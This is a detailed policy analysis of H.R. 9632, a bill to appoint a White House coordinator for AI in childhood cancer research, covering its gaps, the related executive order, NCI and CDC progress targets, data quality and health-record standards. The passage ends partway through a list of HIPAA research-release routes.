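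An executive order established the council, so a president can change its membership with another order. Clinton's original list of members included an AIDS Policy Coordinator. Two weeks after taking office, President Obama replaced that post on the list with the government's chief technology officer, in the White House's *Further Amendments To Executive Order 12859, Establishment Of The Domestic Policy Council* (2009). A president could not remove a seat written into law this way, but could still abolish the council or stop calling meetings.

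### What subsection (a) leaves out

The closest existing model is the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy, which Congress created in the White House in December 2022. Its director also sits on the Domestic Policy Council. The U.S. Code section on the office, *Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy*, sets the director's pay, allows two associate directors and up to 25 staff, and lets the director borrow staff from other agencies. It takes up more than two pages of small print, while subsection (a) of H.R. 9632 has three sentences.

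The bill sets no deadline for the President to appoint the coordinator. The word "shall" makes the appointment a duty, but the bill provides no penalty for delay, and a court would be unlikely to force a president to choose an adviser. The bill also requires no particular qualifications, so the President could pick a childhood cancer specialist, a software executive or an official who already has a full-time job.

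The bill also sets no salary or term of office and provides no staff. Until Congress appropriated money for an office, the Coordinator would probably rely on staff lent by the agencies being coordinated.

The most serious gap is that the Coordinator would lack power over agencies. The Coordinator could recommend that NCI pay for a project, but NCI could decline. The pandemic director has somewhat more influence, with duties to give agency heads "strategic direction" and to help develop measures of their performance. That office also uses the President's budget to address problems it identifies, while the Coordinator would have no formal role in the budget.

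The bill doesn't provide for Senate confirmation, and the Constitution probably doesn't require it for a post with so little power. The Congressional Research Service's *The Appointments Clause* (2026) explains that, under the Supreme Court's test, the constitutional rules on appointments cover people who hold a continuing position established by law and exercise "significant authority", such as making rules, enforcing them or deciding cases. Purely advisory work may not qualify. Skipping confirmation would make the appointment faster, but senators would lose a public hearing at which to question the nominee and ask for commitments.

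Giving the Coordinator control over money would fix the weakness but could make Senate confirmation necessary again. The Court has suggested, without deciding, that the power to determine who is eligible for federal funds may count as significant authority. The Senate must confirm "principal" officers, and one sign that an officer is "inferior" is having a superior other than the President. A Coordinator who controlled grants and answered only to the President might therefore need Senate confirmation. Congress could avoid the problem by putting the post under the health secretary, though that would defeat the purpose of having it in the White House.

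### How the bill differs from the executive order

Much of the bill's wording "codifies and builds on" the 2025 order, as McCaul claims, but the bill assigns the work differently. The order (Federal Register, 2025) gives the lead to the Make America Healthy Again (MAHA) Commission. Trump created the commission in February 2025 to look into childhood illness, and Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. chairs it.

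| Subject | 2025 executive order | H.R. 9632 |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership | MAHA Commission, with the health secretary and the President's advisers on science and on AI | One Coordinator |
| First task | Identify opportunities to speed up AI work at the CCDI | The same |
| NCI-designated cancer centres | Fund research projects there | No mention |
| Private companies | Encourage them to use the most advanced technologies against childhood cancer | No such duty |
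| Money | Find more "from existing Federal funds" for the CCDI and other childhood cancer programmes | Authorize new appropriations |
| Health records | Bring AI into work on data exchange, in consultation with the science adviser, and finish standards | The same tasks, without the consultation |
| Report to Congress | None | One, within 180 days |

NCI-designated cancer centres are leading research hospitals and institutes that NCI recognises and helps to fund. Under the order, funding research at these centres is one way to speed up AI at the CCDI. The bill's drafters cut that passage, and with it the only mention of paying for research projects, which helps to explain the odd wording about the bill's $100 million.

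Leaving out private companies should make less difference, because the bill doesn't stop NCI from working with them, which HHS has already promised. The bill still mentions private-sector research as a use for health records.

Both texts take their definition of AI from a 2020 law. The definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals people have set. It is broad enough to include both a chatbot and a fairly simple program that estimates a child's risk of relapse, so the Coordinator could count a good deal of ordinary data analysis as AI.

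Strictly, codifying an executive order means passing a law that refers to it and adopts its terms. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a guide for members of Congress, gives the example of sanctions on Russia. After Congress wrote several sanctions orders into law, a president could end those sanctions only as the law allowed. H.R. 9632 does not mention Executive Order 14355. If the bill passed, a later president could still revoke the order, which would end the parts that the bill leaves out. The Coordinator, the work on health records and the authorizations would remain.

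Executive orders can be short-lived when the parties disagree about them. Richards describes an order on union membership notices that the first President Bush issued in 1992. Clinton revoked it in 1993, the second President Bush undid Clinton's revocation in 2001, and Obama reversed Bush's decision in 2009. Childhood cancer doesn't divide the parties like this, so a deliberate repeal seems unlikely.

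The bigger risk is that the order will be neglected. It depends on the MAHA Commission, which exists only by executive order and is closely identified with Trump and Kennedy. If the next president dissolves the commission, no one will lead the order's main task. A permanent post created by law would solve that problem, which is the best argument for codifying the order.

### What the order has produced

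Apart from the budget increase that HHS announced on the day of the signing, the clearest result is HHS's plan, *Embracing AI to Combat Childhood Cancer*. It is an Agency Priority Goal for fiscal years 2026 and 2027, which is a public commitment with targets and quarterly updates. Warren Kibbe, NCI's deputy director for data science and strategy, leads it. His deputy is Joseph Rogers, an informatics scientist at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which supports many of the state cancer registries. Each has a team of four. The plan assigns every task to NCI, CDC or both, and its list of leaders includes no one from the MAHA Commission or the White House.

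The first update covers October 2025 to March 2026. During that time, NCI added patients, tumour sequences and pathology images to the CCDI, along with tools for organising pathology reports and other data. It counted one AI analysis project towards a target of four. NCI was also working with the Department of Energy on RADIANCE, a project that uses machine learning and language models to put data into a standard structure and analyse images of tumour tissue. HHS describes the AI projects as "still in early stages" and gives no results from them.

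Two further steps were on track at the time of the update. NCI planned to hold a workshop by the end of September 2026 to choose possible AI projects, and to have a contract for AI software by the end of December. NCI was still deciding which projects to pursue a year after Trump signed the order.

CDC's part was less advanced. Four of the plan's eight measures, all involving CDC, had no starting value, and the table still contained a drafter's note that read "turn this into milestones?" CDC does have a working cloud system that uses AI to pick out childhood cancers from pathology reports, and six state registries have piloted it. But HHS says CDC built it to support an earlier law, the Childhood Cancer STAR Act.

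Much of the plan is also hard to credit to the order. The CCDI was already collecting cases and sequencing tumours, and would almost certainly have continued without it. The order may have led to the AI projects or given them higher priority, but HHS claims only that the CCDI's direction is "informed by and directly aligned with" the order. The firmest conclusion is that the order gave existing programmes shared targets and more attention from senior officials.

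### The case for a White House coordinator

The argument for the post is that no single department controls everything AI research on childhood cancer needs. NCI, CDC and the FDA all belong to HHS, so the health secretary can settle disagreements among them. But the secretary can't give orders to the Department of Energy, which has some of the government's most powerful computers, or to the White House budget office. A coordinator close to the President could bring these agencies together and get a decision.

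Former officials make this case about pandemics in NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely*. One said that agencies sometimes struggle to coordinate alone and "somebody needs to break the tie". Another blamed staff turnover for the White House's failure to finish new rules on risky pathogen research, which Trump ordered in 2025 with deadlines of up to 180 days. The officials are defending the kind of work they used to do, but the missed deadlines are documented.

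A named coordinator would also give families and members of Congress one person to question. At present they would have to work out whether to call Kibbe, Kennedy, the commission or the President's science adviser. It is less clear how much the Coordinator would have to answer. Presidents of both parties have often refused to let close advisers testify to Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *The Debate Over Selected Presidential Assistants and Advisors* describes a similar dispute over Obama's policy "czars", a nickname for White House officials who lead work on one large issue.

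### The case that the post duplicates existing work

The Coordinator's only specific duty is to find opportunities for AI at the CCDI. Kibbe's team is already doing that, with a workshop, a budget and direct knowledge of the data. NCI and CDC have a joint plan, and NCI connected with the Department of Energy without a White House coordinator. A new official with no staff would have to ask the same people for information and might mostly add meetings. H.R. 9632 also lacks the pandemic law's requirement that the director not duplicate other agencies' work unnecessarily.

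The history of the pandemic office should also worry supporters. It had 15 employees at its peak in 2024, according to NOTUS, and wrote a guide to handling outbreaks. The Biden staff then left, and Gerald Parker, whom the Trump administration had appointed to lead the office, resigned, though Think Global Health, a health policy publication, reported that the office had lacked a director since Trump's inauguration. The office was empty by mid-2025 and stayed empty for about a year, through a record measles outbreak. In July 2026, the administration brought in Sara Brenner from HHS to run it with no other staff.

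The law had not changed in the meantime. Lawrence Gostin, a professor of health law at Georgetown University, told KVIA that a president can't dismantle an agency that Congress has set up. Other experts in the same report said a president can achieve much the same effect by not staffing or funding the agency.

Posts like this are often vacant. KFF's *Key Global Health Positions and Officials in the U.S. Government* listed Brenner as still in charge on 10 November 2026, but listed no one as director of the Office of National AIDS Policy or as US Coordinator for Global Health Security.

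The comparison with the pandemic office is somewhat unfair to H.R. 9632. Pandemic policy became bitterly partisan after COVID-19, and the Trump administration had little wish to keep an office its predecessor had set up. AI for childhood cancer is Trump's own cause, so he would have more reason to fill the coordinator's post. The post is more likely to go unfilled under a later president who did not choose the cause. Supporters want a law so that the work continues under such a president, but the pandemic office shows that a law alone may not ensure this.

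A coordinator could help, but the bill assigns the post to the wrong problem. The CCDI already has capable leaders. Someone at the White House could help more with disputes between departments, such as those over computing time or access to data, which the bill doesn't mention. Congress could rewrite the coordinator's duty to cover those disputes and set a deadline for the appointment. The President could also reduce the duplication without changing the text by appointing Kibbe.

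### The report due after 180 days

Subsection (d) requires the health secretary to report to Congress once, within 180 days of enactment, on "the implementation of this section". That section contains all of the bill's working provisions, so the report would have to cover the Coordinator, the CCDI and the health-records standards. The Secretary would be describing the work of the Coordinator, a White House official who does not answer to HHS and would not have to report anything.

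Subsection (e) would send the report to two House committees (Energy and Commerce; Science, Space, and Technology) and two Senate committees (Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions; Commerce, Science, and Transportation). In each chamber, one of these committees handles health and the other handles science. The list does not include the appropriations committees. The bill does not require HHS to publish the report, so parents and researchers might see it only if a committee or the department released it.

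Six months is very early for a report, because the President might not have appointed a coordinator by then and Congress might not have provided any money. Even with funding, NIH usually needs more than six months to turn a grant application into an award. The report could show whether the work had started, but not whether AI had helped any patients. Congress gave the pandemic office 18 months to submit its first report to committees and asked for another every two years.

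Later enactment could make the report more useful. If a reintroduced bill became law with the FDA fee renewal at the end of September 2027, the report would be due in late March 2028. The two-year HHS plan would have ended by then, so the Secretary could include its final results.

A useful report would contain:

- the Coordinator's name, date of appointment, staff and other jobs, or the reason the post was still empty;
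- each opportunity the Coordinator had found at the CCDI, with the agency responsible, the likely cost and a date, and a note of which ones NCI was already pursuing;
- how much money Congress had provided and how much of it had reached researchers;
- for every AI project, the question it was meant to answer, the data it used and how its results compared with current practice, including the failures;
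- starting values for the measures in the HHS plan that still lacked them;
- the health-records standards that remained unfinished, and when HHS expected to finish them;
- any dispute between agencies that the Coordinator had settled, since this would be the best evidence that the post was worth having.

Most of these items would be far more useful if readers could compare them with those in a second report. The authorizations run for five years, so an annual report through 2031, with copies to the appropriations committees, would be better than a single one. This change would add only a few words to subsections (d) and (e).

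## Preparing childhood cancer data for AI

Before software can learn from childhood cancer records, someone has to collect and clean them, label them consistently and put them in a common format. Data prepared this way are "AI-ready", and two items in subsection (b) of the U.S. Congress draft deal with this preparation. One would have the Coordinator look for ways to make "data platforms and tools" available through the CCDI. The other concerns consolidating data from multiple sources.

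NCI already offers at least eight platforms and tools, so the item on platforms would mostly mean adding to them or improving them. The draft doesn't define "consolidating", which could mean copying every hospital's records into one database or linking the records where they are. The CCDI does some of both.

### What the CCDI already offers

Researchers usually start at the CCDI Hub. Its search page, the Explore Dashboard, lets them filter patients by age, diagnosis or sample type and see which files exist for those patients. The Hub also links to the CCDI's other main resources, according to the National Cancer Institute's *Childhood Cancer Data Initiative Data Ecosystem Platforms and Tools*.

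| Resource | Use |
|---|---|
| cBioPortal Cancer Data Explorer | Searching tumours by gene or mutation without downloading large files |
| Childhood Cancer Clinical Data Commons | Browsing patients' diagnoses and basic details in a common format |
| Childhood Cancer Data Catalog | Finding other databases on childhood cancer |
| Molecular Targets Platform | Looking up molecules that a drug might attack |
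| National Childhood Cancer Registry | Studying how many young people get cancer and how long they live |
| Data Federation Resource | Searching several organisations' databases at once |
| Participant Index | Matching the different ID codes that belong to one patient |

In *Childhood Cancer Data Initiative Virtual Symposium Series*, slides for an NCI webinar in March, Kibbe, Shern and colleagues (2026) counted 40 studies available to researchers. The Hub had received nearly 14,500 visits in a year, which is respectable for a small field, but downloads are a better sign that people are using the data. In January 2026 the CCDI's tumour-testing data were the second most downloaded collection by volume in the Genomic Data Commons, NCI's large store of cancer genomes, after a breast cancer collection. A few teams copying very large files could account for much of that volume.

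Childhood cancer data are easier to find than to use. In September 2025, the National Cancer Institute (NCI) held a "Data Jamboree" on childhood cancer for more than 120 people in 23 teams. Boja, Ghosh and colleagues report in *Sustainable Community-Wide Model to Enhance Cancer Data Usage and Utility* that several projects produced findings worth publishing, but they describe reusing such data as a challenge, especially for rare diseases.

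### One child's data, from consent to database

The Molecular Characterization Initiative, the CCDI's free tumour-testing programme, is open to patients at hospitals that belong to the Children's Oncology Group. It accepts newly diagnosed patients aged 25 or younger who have not started treatment and who have one of five kinds of cancer: a brain or spinal cord tumour, a soft tissue sarcoma, high-risk neuroblastoma (a cancer of immature nerve cells), Ewing sarcoma that has spread, or a tumour on a list of rare types.

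Parents first give consent through Project:EveryChild, the group's patient registry and tissue bank. Taking part is voluntary. The group assigns the child a code, which staff later use to match samples, test results and follow-up records without using a name.

The hospital then sends tumour tissue and blood to a laboratory at Nationwide Children's Hospital in Columbus, Ohio. The blood serves as the normal sample. A mutation found only in the tumour arose there, while one also found in the blood has probably been in the child's cells since birth.

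Technicians extract DNA and RNA, and the hospital's Institute for Genomic Medicine runs three main tests:

- Exome sequencing reads the parts of the DNA that carry instructions for making proteins, in both the tumour and the blood.
- An RNA test looks for gene fusions, in which two separate genes have joined together. Some fusions drive a cancer's growth, and drugs exist against a few of them.
- A methylation test measures chemical tags on the tumour's DNA. Their pattern differs between tumour types and helps doctors tell similar-looking tumours apart.

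The child's doctor receives a report within two weeks, according to HHS. The webinar slides give 21 days in one place and two to three weeks in another. Part of the difference may be due to when the count starts, since *The impact of focused federal initiatives on pediatric cancer research* (Jagu, Smith and colleagues, 2025) gives 14 days after the laboratory receives the specimen. Either way, the results can arrive early enough to affect treatment.

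Staff then remove the child's personal details and send the data to the CCDI. They send new molecular results every month and clinical information every six months. Anyone can view the microscope images of the tumour. The genetic data are more sensitive, so they go into an NIH database called dbGaP, and researchers must apply for access. A scientist searching the Hub can find the child's record under its code, along with the records of similar patients elsewhere.

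Many children's samples don't complete all these steps. Kibbe and colleagues followed the first 2,906 patients with brain and spinal cord tumours to enrol. The laboratory lacked tumour tissue, blood or both for 443 of them, and samples from another 135 were too small or too poor in quality. The exome test failed for 121 more. That left exome results for 2,207 patients (76%). The number of complete records is therefore lower than the 10,000 patients enrolled by July 2026.

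The gaps may also be more common among children with some of the deadliest tumours. Surgeons can take only a tiny piece of a brainstem tumour, for example, and small samples probably fail more often. A program's training data would then include too few of the children who most need help.

### What the testing has found

The initiative's best-known result, as reported by HHS, is that 14% of the children analysed had germline mutations, which are present in every cell of the body and usually come from a parent. Everyone has some harmless inherited variants, so the figure must refer to children with mutations that raise the risk of cancer. Jagu, Smith and colleagues use that narrower description and give a figure of about 13%.

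The rate varies by disease. Kibbe and colleagues found such mutations in 297 of 2,207 patients with brain and spinal cord tumours (13%) and in 10% of those with soft tissue sarcomas. Children with extremely rare cancers were nearly twice as likely to have one, according to HHS. None of these figures applies to childhood cancer as a whole, because the initiative tests only certain types. Finding a risky mutation does not prove that it caused a child's tumour, but it gives the family a reason to see a genetic counsellor and to have parents and siblings tested.

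Testing also helped refine the diagnosis for 223 (30%) of the 749 patients whose results NCI's partners reviewed. It led to a targeted drug for 80 (11%), and a similar number joined a clinical trial. Among 53 patients whose sarcomas doctors could not classify under the microscope, 32 had a gene fusion, and some of those fusions define a specific disease.

Many of these patients would otherwise have gone without such tests. In Pediatric MATCH, an earlier trial that assigned drugs according to tumour mutations, only 28% of participants had evidence of previous molecular testing. The initiative is therefore already useful to patients, whether or not the data later prove useful for AI. But the 749 cases don't show whether testing helped anyone live longer. Finding out would take several more years and a comparison with similar children who had no testing.

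### Searching data without moving them

The traditional way to combine records is to put them all in one repository, as the Genomic Data Commons does. This is convenient for AI because a researcher can learn one format, apply for access once and run a program on all the records.

*Cancer genomic data systems in precision oncology* (Torrents, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026), a technical paper for a *Lancet Oncology* commission, notes that researchers usually download their own copies of data from a repository. This takes a long time, and it is hard to control what happens to the copies afterwards. Some countries' laws also prevent researchers from pooling patients' data in one place.

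In a federated system, each organisation keeps its own data. The partners agree on common names and formats for the main facts about a patient, and each provides an application programming interface (API), a standard way for one computer system to query another. A researcher looking for children under five with rhabdomyosarcoma can then send one query to every partner. Each partner's system returns the location and a description of the matching records. To get the files, the researcher still has to apply to the organisation that holds them.

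The National Cancer Institute (NCI) lists four initial partners in the CCDI's federation: the Kids First Data Resource Center, the Pediatric Cancer Data Commons, St. Jude Cloud and the Treehouse Childhood Cancer initiative. NCI also keeps central collections, including the results of the tumour testing. The CCDI therefore mixes federated and central data, which Torrents and colleagues say is how most researchers combine cancer data in practice.

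The main weakness of this arrangement for AI is that it federates the search but not access to the records. Finding, say, 40 children with the same rare tumour across four databases is helpful, but a program can't learn from a list of where their records are. HHS acknowledges that access across the partners "is not currently seamless".

Torrents and colleagues describe one solution, "data visiting", in which researchers log in to the data holder's secure cloud system and analyse the data there. Genomics England, a British government company, does this with more than 100,000 genomes. Data visiting protects patients better than downloads do, but it can be expensive, and a researcher who needs two organisations' data has to set up the analysis twice and merge the results.

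A federation can also train one AI model in several places. Each hospital trains a copy on its own patients' data and sends only the changes to the model to a central computer, which combines them. STRONG-AYA, a European project on cancer in adolescents and young adults, has built a related system that analyses data at the source. It links national networks in the Netherlands, France, Italy, Poland and the United Kingdom, according to *A Blueprint for National and International Healthcare Data Ecosystems*. In March 2026, NCI included "distributed AI" among the research topics it was interested in supporting, so the CCDI may take a similar approach.

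Congress could make the draft clearer by replacing "consolidating" with "consolidating or linking". A literal reading favours a single repository, which some hospitals would refuse to join. Shared analysis would serve the same purpose and let hospitals keep control of their patients' data.

### Progress towards the government's targets

HHS's two-year plan is the best public measure of the work's progress. The table gives the plan's figures at the start, after six months and at the deadline.

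| Measure | October 2025 | March 2026 | Target, October 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer cases shared through the Hub | 23,802 | 24,621 | 30,000 |
| Partner organisations | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Patients with genomic data | 7,023 | 7,842 | 8,500 |
| Pathology slide images | 3,908 | 4,407 | 5,000 |
| Additional tools | None counted | 1 suite (MOSSAIC) | 2 |
| AI analysis projects | None counted | 1 | 4 |

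At its current pace, the CCDI would not reach its target of 30,000 cases by the October 2027 deadline, although HHS says it is on track. The number of cases rose by 819 in the first six months. Three more half-years at that pace would bring the total to 27,078, and the CCDI would not reach 30,000 until mid-2029. To meet the deadline, it would have to add about 1,790 cases every six months, more than twice as many as in the first six.

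The number of patients with genomic data also rose by 819, and these are almost certainly the same children. If so, nearly all the recent growth in the Hub's own cases came from the CCDI's Molecular Characterization Initiative.

HHS's count of 24,621 includes only cases from research that the CCDI led or funded directly, so even a large hospital that joined the federation would count towards the target for partners but not the one for cases. Researchers can already find another 30,717 cases from the Childhood Cancer Survivor Study and St. Jude through the Hub, but HHS lists these separately. If HHS changed the rule to include them, it would have passed its target of 30,000 cases before starting work towards it.

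It is similarly unclear whether the CCDI has already met its target for partners. HHS counted four in its update, but *Childhood Cancer Data Initiative Participant Index*, an NCI paper by Jagu, Guidry Auvil and colleagues published in April 2026, lists six members of the federation. The additional two are a catalogue of circular DNA found in childhood tumours and a solid tumour programme at Indiana University. Either they joined around the time of the update or HHS uses a stricter definition.

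The genomic target of 8,500 patients is too easy to meet. At the pace of the first six months, NCI would have passed it by about the end of August 2026, more than a year early. NCI also promised in the plan to add at least 1,200 new genomic cases a year. Two years at that minimum would bring the total to 9,423, so NCI could reach 8,500 without adding as many cases as it promised.

The plan gives two targets for pathology slides, 3,000 in the text and 5,000 in the table. The lower figure must be out of date or a mistake, because NCI already had 3,908 slides when the plan began. Even the higher target should have been achievable by November 2026.

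The target for AI projects is harder to interpret. HHS counts projects that NCI supports or carries out, provided that their data and results go into the CCDI, so a project can count even if its software is useless. NCI had also funded such work before the executive order. *Eight Research Projects Receive Funding from NCI’s Childhood Cancer Data Initiative* lists 2023 grants for work that included using machine learning to identify types of acute myeloid leukaemia and automatically classifying soft tissue sarcomas from microscope images.

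The four measures without a starting value also have no numerical target. The table instead lists tasks, such as getting access to a dashboard. HHS calls setting the missing targets a milestone but gives no due date.

The plan measures how many records there are but not how complete they are. For many uses of AI, records of 10,000 patients with full treatment histories and outcomes would be more useful than records of 30,000 patients without them. Congress would learn much more if the plan also measured, for example, the share of patients with a known treatment and a follow-up report from the past year.

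### Where the data fall short

The simplest fault is an inconsistent label. Torrents and colleagues describe three datasets that call breast tumours "BRCA", "invasive breast cancer" and "invasive ductal adenocarcinoma". A researcher can't tell from the names alone whether these are the same disease. Similarly, in childhood cancer, older records may describe a brainstem tumour as DIPG, while the current international classification puts most such tumours under "diffuse midline glioma, H3 K27-altered". Software that treats each name as a separate disease would split one small group of patients into two even smaller ones.

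St. Jude has developed a portal called Cancer Classifications for Kids to align these labels, and NCI has accepted it, according to OncoDaily's *Federated API Marks One Year of Transforming Pediatric Cancer Data Sharing*. But a common vocabulary can't correct a wrong diagnosis. If testing refines the diagnosis for 30% of patients, databases from before such tests presumably contain many imprecise diagnoses, and a program would learn from them as if they were correct. Even the new methylation test could not assign a class to about 10% of the brain and spinal cord tumours.

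Two decades ago, neuroblastoma specialists solved the labelling problem before they pooled their data. *Data-sharing efforts create breakthroughs in pediatric cancer research* (Kollmer, 2025), a University of Chicago article, describes how doctors from North America, Australia, Europe and Japan agreed on a data dictionary that defined each fact about a patient. They then combined records on 8,800 children, at first in an Excel spreadsheet, and used them to create a risk classification system that doctors now use worldwide. The database has since grown to more than 26,000 patients and supported over 40 studies. It is the best precedent for the CCDI, and its success depended more on getting doctors to agree than on advanced software.

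Duplicate records are harder to spot. One child may have a code from the hospital, another from a clinical trial and a third from a laboratory that grew cells from the tumour. Unless the codes are linked, the child's three partial records look like three patients. This can mislead AI developers in particular, because they normally test a program on patients it has not seen. If the same child is in both the training data and the test data under different codes, the program will look more accurate than it is.

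The CCDI's Participant Index is meant to match these codes. If two hospitals report the same specimen code for a patient, the index also links the hospitals' own codes for that child. By October 2025 it had linked records in two or more sources for 63,875 of its 443,476 participants, or 14%. The rest may appear in only one source, or the index may not yet have the information to match them. The index doesn't merge duplicates or resolve conflicts between sources. Jagu, Guidry Auvil and colleagues leave both tasks to the researcher.

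They recommend that future studies use privacy-preserving record linkage, in which every hospital uses the same method to turn names and birth dates into a scrambled code. The codes for one child then match across hospitals, and nobody has to share the child's name. This is hard to apply to older datasets that no longer contain names or birth dates. Linking records also makes a child with a very rare disease easier to identify, even without a name, because the combined record contains more detail.

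AI can't use a tumour's mutations to learn which drug works unless the record also shows which treatment the child received and what happened next. Kibbe and colleagues write that the impact of molecular data depends on a connection to clinical data, "particularly treatment and outcomes". The Molecular Characterization Initiative started in 2022, so its first patients won't reach five years from diagnosis until 2027. The Childhood Cancer Survivor Study has decades of follow-up, but only on people diagnosed between 1970 and 1999. NCI plans to recruit survivors diagnosed more recently.

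The patients in the data also differ from the children doctors will treat. The tumour-testing initiative excludes leukaemia, the most common childhood cancer. It relies mostly on Children's Oncology Group hospitals, which may treat as few as 80% of American patients. Patients elsewhere, including many older teenagers and young adults at adult hospitals, are much less likely to be included. NCI has created a way for some of them to join and says it will expand the initiative to more hospitals and to children whose cancer has returned.

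The National Childhood Cancer Registry is meant to cover patients wherever they receive care, but it is incomplete too. According to the *NCCR Winter Feature* from the North American Association of Central Cancer Registries, the October 2025 update drew on 20 registries that cover about 53% of Americans aged 0 to 39. It included diagnoses only up to 2022. A program trained on patients from some states and hospitals may work less well in others, and developers won't know unless they test it there.

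Researchers may not be allowed to use a record even if it is complete and well labelled. Each organisation in the federation has its own access rules, and so do individual datasets within dbGaP. Some rules allow any health research, while others allow work on only one disease. The same child can appear in datasets of both kinds, so a team building a general model of childhood cancer might be allowed to use the child's data from one source but not the other. More money for the CCDI could speed up access applications, but it could not remove restrictions that come from the family's original consent.

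## Sharing health records while families keep control

Most of what doctors learn about a child's cancer stays in hospital records and insurance claims and never reaches a research database. Subsection (c) of the bill would have the health secretary fit AI into "current work on interoperability" so that these records and claims can inform research and trial design. Interoperability means that different computer systems can exchange data and interpret them the same way. The secretary would also have to "work to finalize" standards for patient data used with AI. These standards would have to account for structured data, such as a blood count in a fixed field, and unstructured data, such as a doctor's note.

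A claim is a bill to an insurer. If someone can link two insurers' files, claims can show that a girl received a certain drug at six and saw a heart specialist in another city at 20. They won't show whether her tumour shrank, which her hospital record will, but often only in a doctor's typed notes.

The draft would require HHS only to "work to finalize" the standards, and it neither names them nor sets a deadline. HHS can't finish them alone because Health Level Seven (HL7), a non-profit, writes the main exchange formats. An HHS office, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), then decides which formats a records system must support to earn federal certification.

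ONC has already started on the AI part. In its October final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), ONC looks forward to AI products that combine HL7's newest format with the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of feeding outside information to a language model. The draft would make that goal a legal duty but adds no detail.

### One pathology report, from free text to registry

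A pathologist examining a sample of a six-year-old boy's bladder tumour might write, "Embryonal rhabdomyosarcoma. No FOXO1 rearrangement." A childhood cancer specialist would understand that the boy has a soft tissue cancer without the gene change that marks a more dangerous form, but to a computer the report is a string of letters.

Software or a trained person has to turn the text into fields for the site, the tumour type and the gene result. This is harder than it looks, because a crude search for "FOXO1" would ignore the word "no" and put the boy in the wrong group. Codes then replace the names, so a hospital that writes "embryonal RMS" and one that spells out the name produce the same entry. In the international classification that cancer registries use, the bladder is C67.9 and embryonal rhabdomyosarcoma is 8910/3.

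The hospital and the registry also have to agree on which facts to send. ONC keeps a general list for certified records systems, the United States Core Data for Interoperability (USCDI), but it omits much that cancer researchers need. ONC therefore worked with NCI, CDC, the FDA and the Medicare agency on an additional list, USCDI+ Cancer. According to the *USCDI+ Cancer Registry Public Listening Session* (2024) from ASTP, as ONC was then called, the aim was one set of cancer data that would meet several agencies' needs. The list's registry section covers the minimum needed to report a new case.

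HL7's newest format, Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR, pronounced "fire"), divides a record into small linked units, such as one for the patient, one for the diagnosis and one for each test result. The receiving computer can then identify 8910/3 as a diagnosis and match it to this boy.

HL7's *Central Cancer Registry Reporting Content IG*, a guide to using FHIR for registry reports, combines the units into one document. Every report must have a section on the primary cancer, but the sections on radiotherapy, drugs and test results are optional. A report could meet the standard and still lack the treatment history that AI researchers most need. The guide also has a section for TNM stage, a system designed mainly for adult tumours. According to HHS, registries have separate fields for children's stages, based on the Toronto guidelines, for cases diagnosed since January 2024.

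The document goes to the state's central cancer registry, which matches it with other reports on the boy and counts them all as one case. The registry can then add a version without his name to national data.

In practice, many laboratories still send pathology reports in older HL7 formats, and the FHIR registry guide mainly covers reports from doctors' offices and clinics. HL7 says existing reporting methods waste time and lead to transcription errors and missed cases.

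### CDC's system for finding cases

CDC's National Oncology rapid Ascertainment Hub (NOAH) does some of this work with AI. It converts laboratory reports from several formats into one, then uses language-processing software to classify each report as reportable to a registry, not reportable, or in need of human review.

*CDC's Work to Transform Childhood Cancer Case Reporting*, from the North American Association of Central Cancer Registries, describes an early stage of the pilot. Specialists checked more than 3,100 records in three studies and found that NOAH had classified 94% correctly. That figure doesn't show how many of the roughly 190 errors were missed cancers. This matters because a missed report could leave a child uncounted, while a false alarm takes a reviewer only a few minutes to check.

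Reporting also became faster. In three state registries, the share of cases reported within 60 days of a patient's first contact rose from less than 1% to 33%. But some registries in the project also made other changes, such as asking hospitals to report monthly, sending them figures on their own delays or accepting shorter preliminary records. NOAH probably helped, but these results don't show how much of the gain came from the AI.

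CDC has since extended the pilot to six registries but does not yet know how well NOAH finds childhood cancers. Not every laboratory uses the network that carries the reports, and HHS says CDC still has to judge whether the approach is a viable way to find children's cases.

### Which standards are final

By late 2026, the agencies had settled the list of facts for a registry report but not the FHIR guide for sending them.

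| Standard or rule | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|
| USCDI version 3 | Basic data for certified records systems | Final; the baseline from January 2026 |
| USCDI version 7 | A longer list that adds harmful events during care | Draft in early 2026; ONC planned a final version for July |
| USCDI+ Cancer Registry version 1 | Minimum data for reporting a cancer case | Final since January 2025 |
| FHIR registry guide, version 2.0.0 | Format for sending the case | Draft for ballot and trial use |
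| ONC certification rule (HTI-5) | Requirements for records software | Final in October 2026 |

The first two rows are based on the College of American Pathologists' *New Health IT Final Rule Has Minimal Impact on Pathology* and Healthcare Innovation's *Draft of USCDI Version 7 Includes Adverse Events Data Class*.

HHS's childhood cancer plan calls the cancer registry list a draft, but HHS called it "finalized" in a notice that Knight (2025) passed on to registries in *USCDI+ Cancer Registry Version 1 (January 2025) Minimum Data Element List Updated*. The notice is the better authority because it announced the list's publication after a public comment period. The plan is right that NCI and CDC were still testing the FHIR guide in 2026, and HL7 still labels version 2.0.0 a ballot version.

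Hospitals may not use a data list even when it is final. ASTP's *Advancing Cancer Care through FHIR-Based Reporting* reports that six software companies have promised to support the USCDI+ Cancer data, but a promise is weaker than a certification requirement.

ONC has been cutting those requirements. Vaidya (2026) reported in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* that the October rule removed 14 and revised seven. ONC had proposed in its *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart* to drop the requirement on sending data to cancer registries from 1 January 2027. NAACCR's *ASTP/ONC HTI-5 Proposed Rule Implications for Cancer Registry Reporting* links that proposal to the move from an older document format to FHIR. Dropping the requirement makes sense once the FHIR guide is ready, but if it ends before then, software companies will have less reason to support either format.

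### What families can decide now

The Privacy Rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) governs what hospitals, doctors and insurers may do with identifiable health information. A parent normally acts as a young child's "personal representative" and can see the record, get a copy and ask for corrections. State law makes some exceptions, such as when a teenager may consent to treatment alone.

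These rights don't amount to a veto. A hospital can share a child's record for treatment and billing without asking the parents, and it must report the cancer to the state registry where state law requires it. A hospital can release data for research in four main ways:

- A parent signs an authorization.
- An ethics or privacy board waives the authorization because the privacy risk is minimal and the study would not be practicable otherwise.
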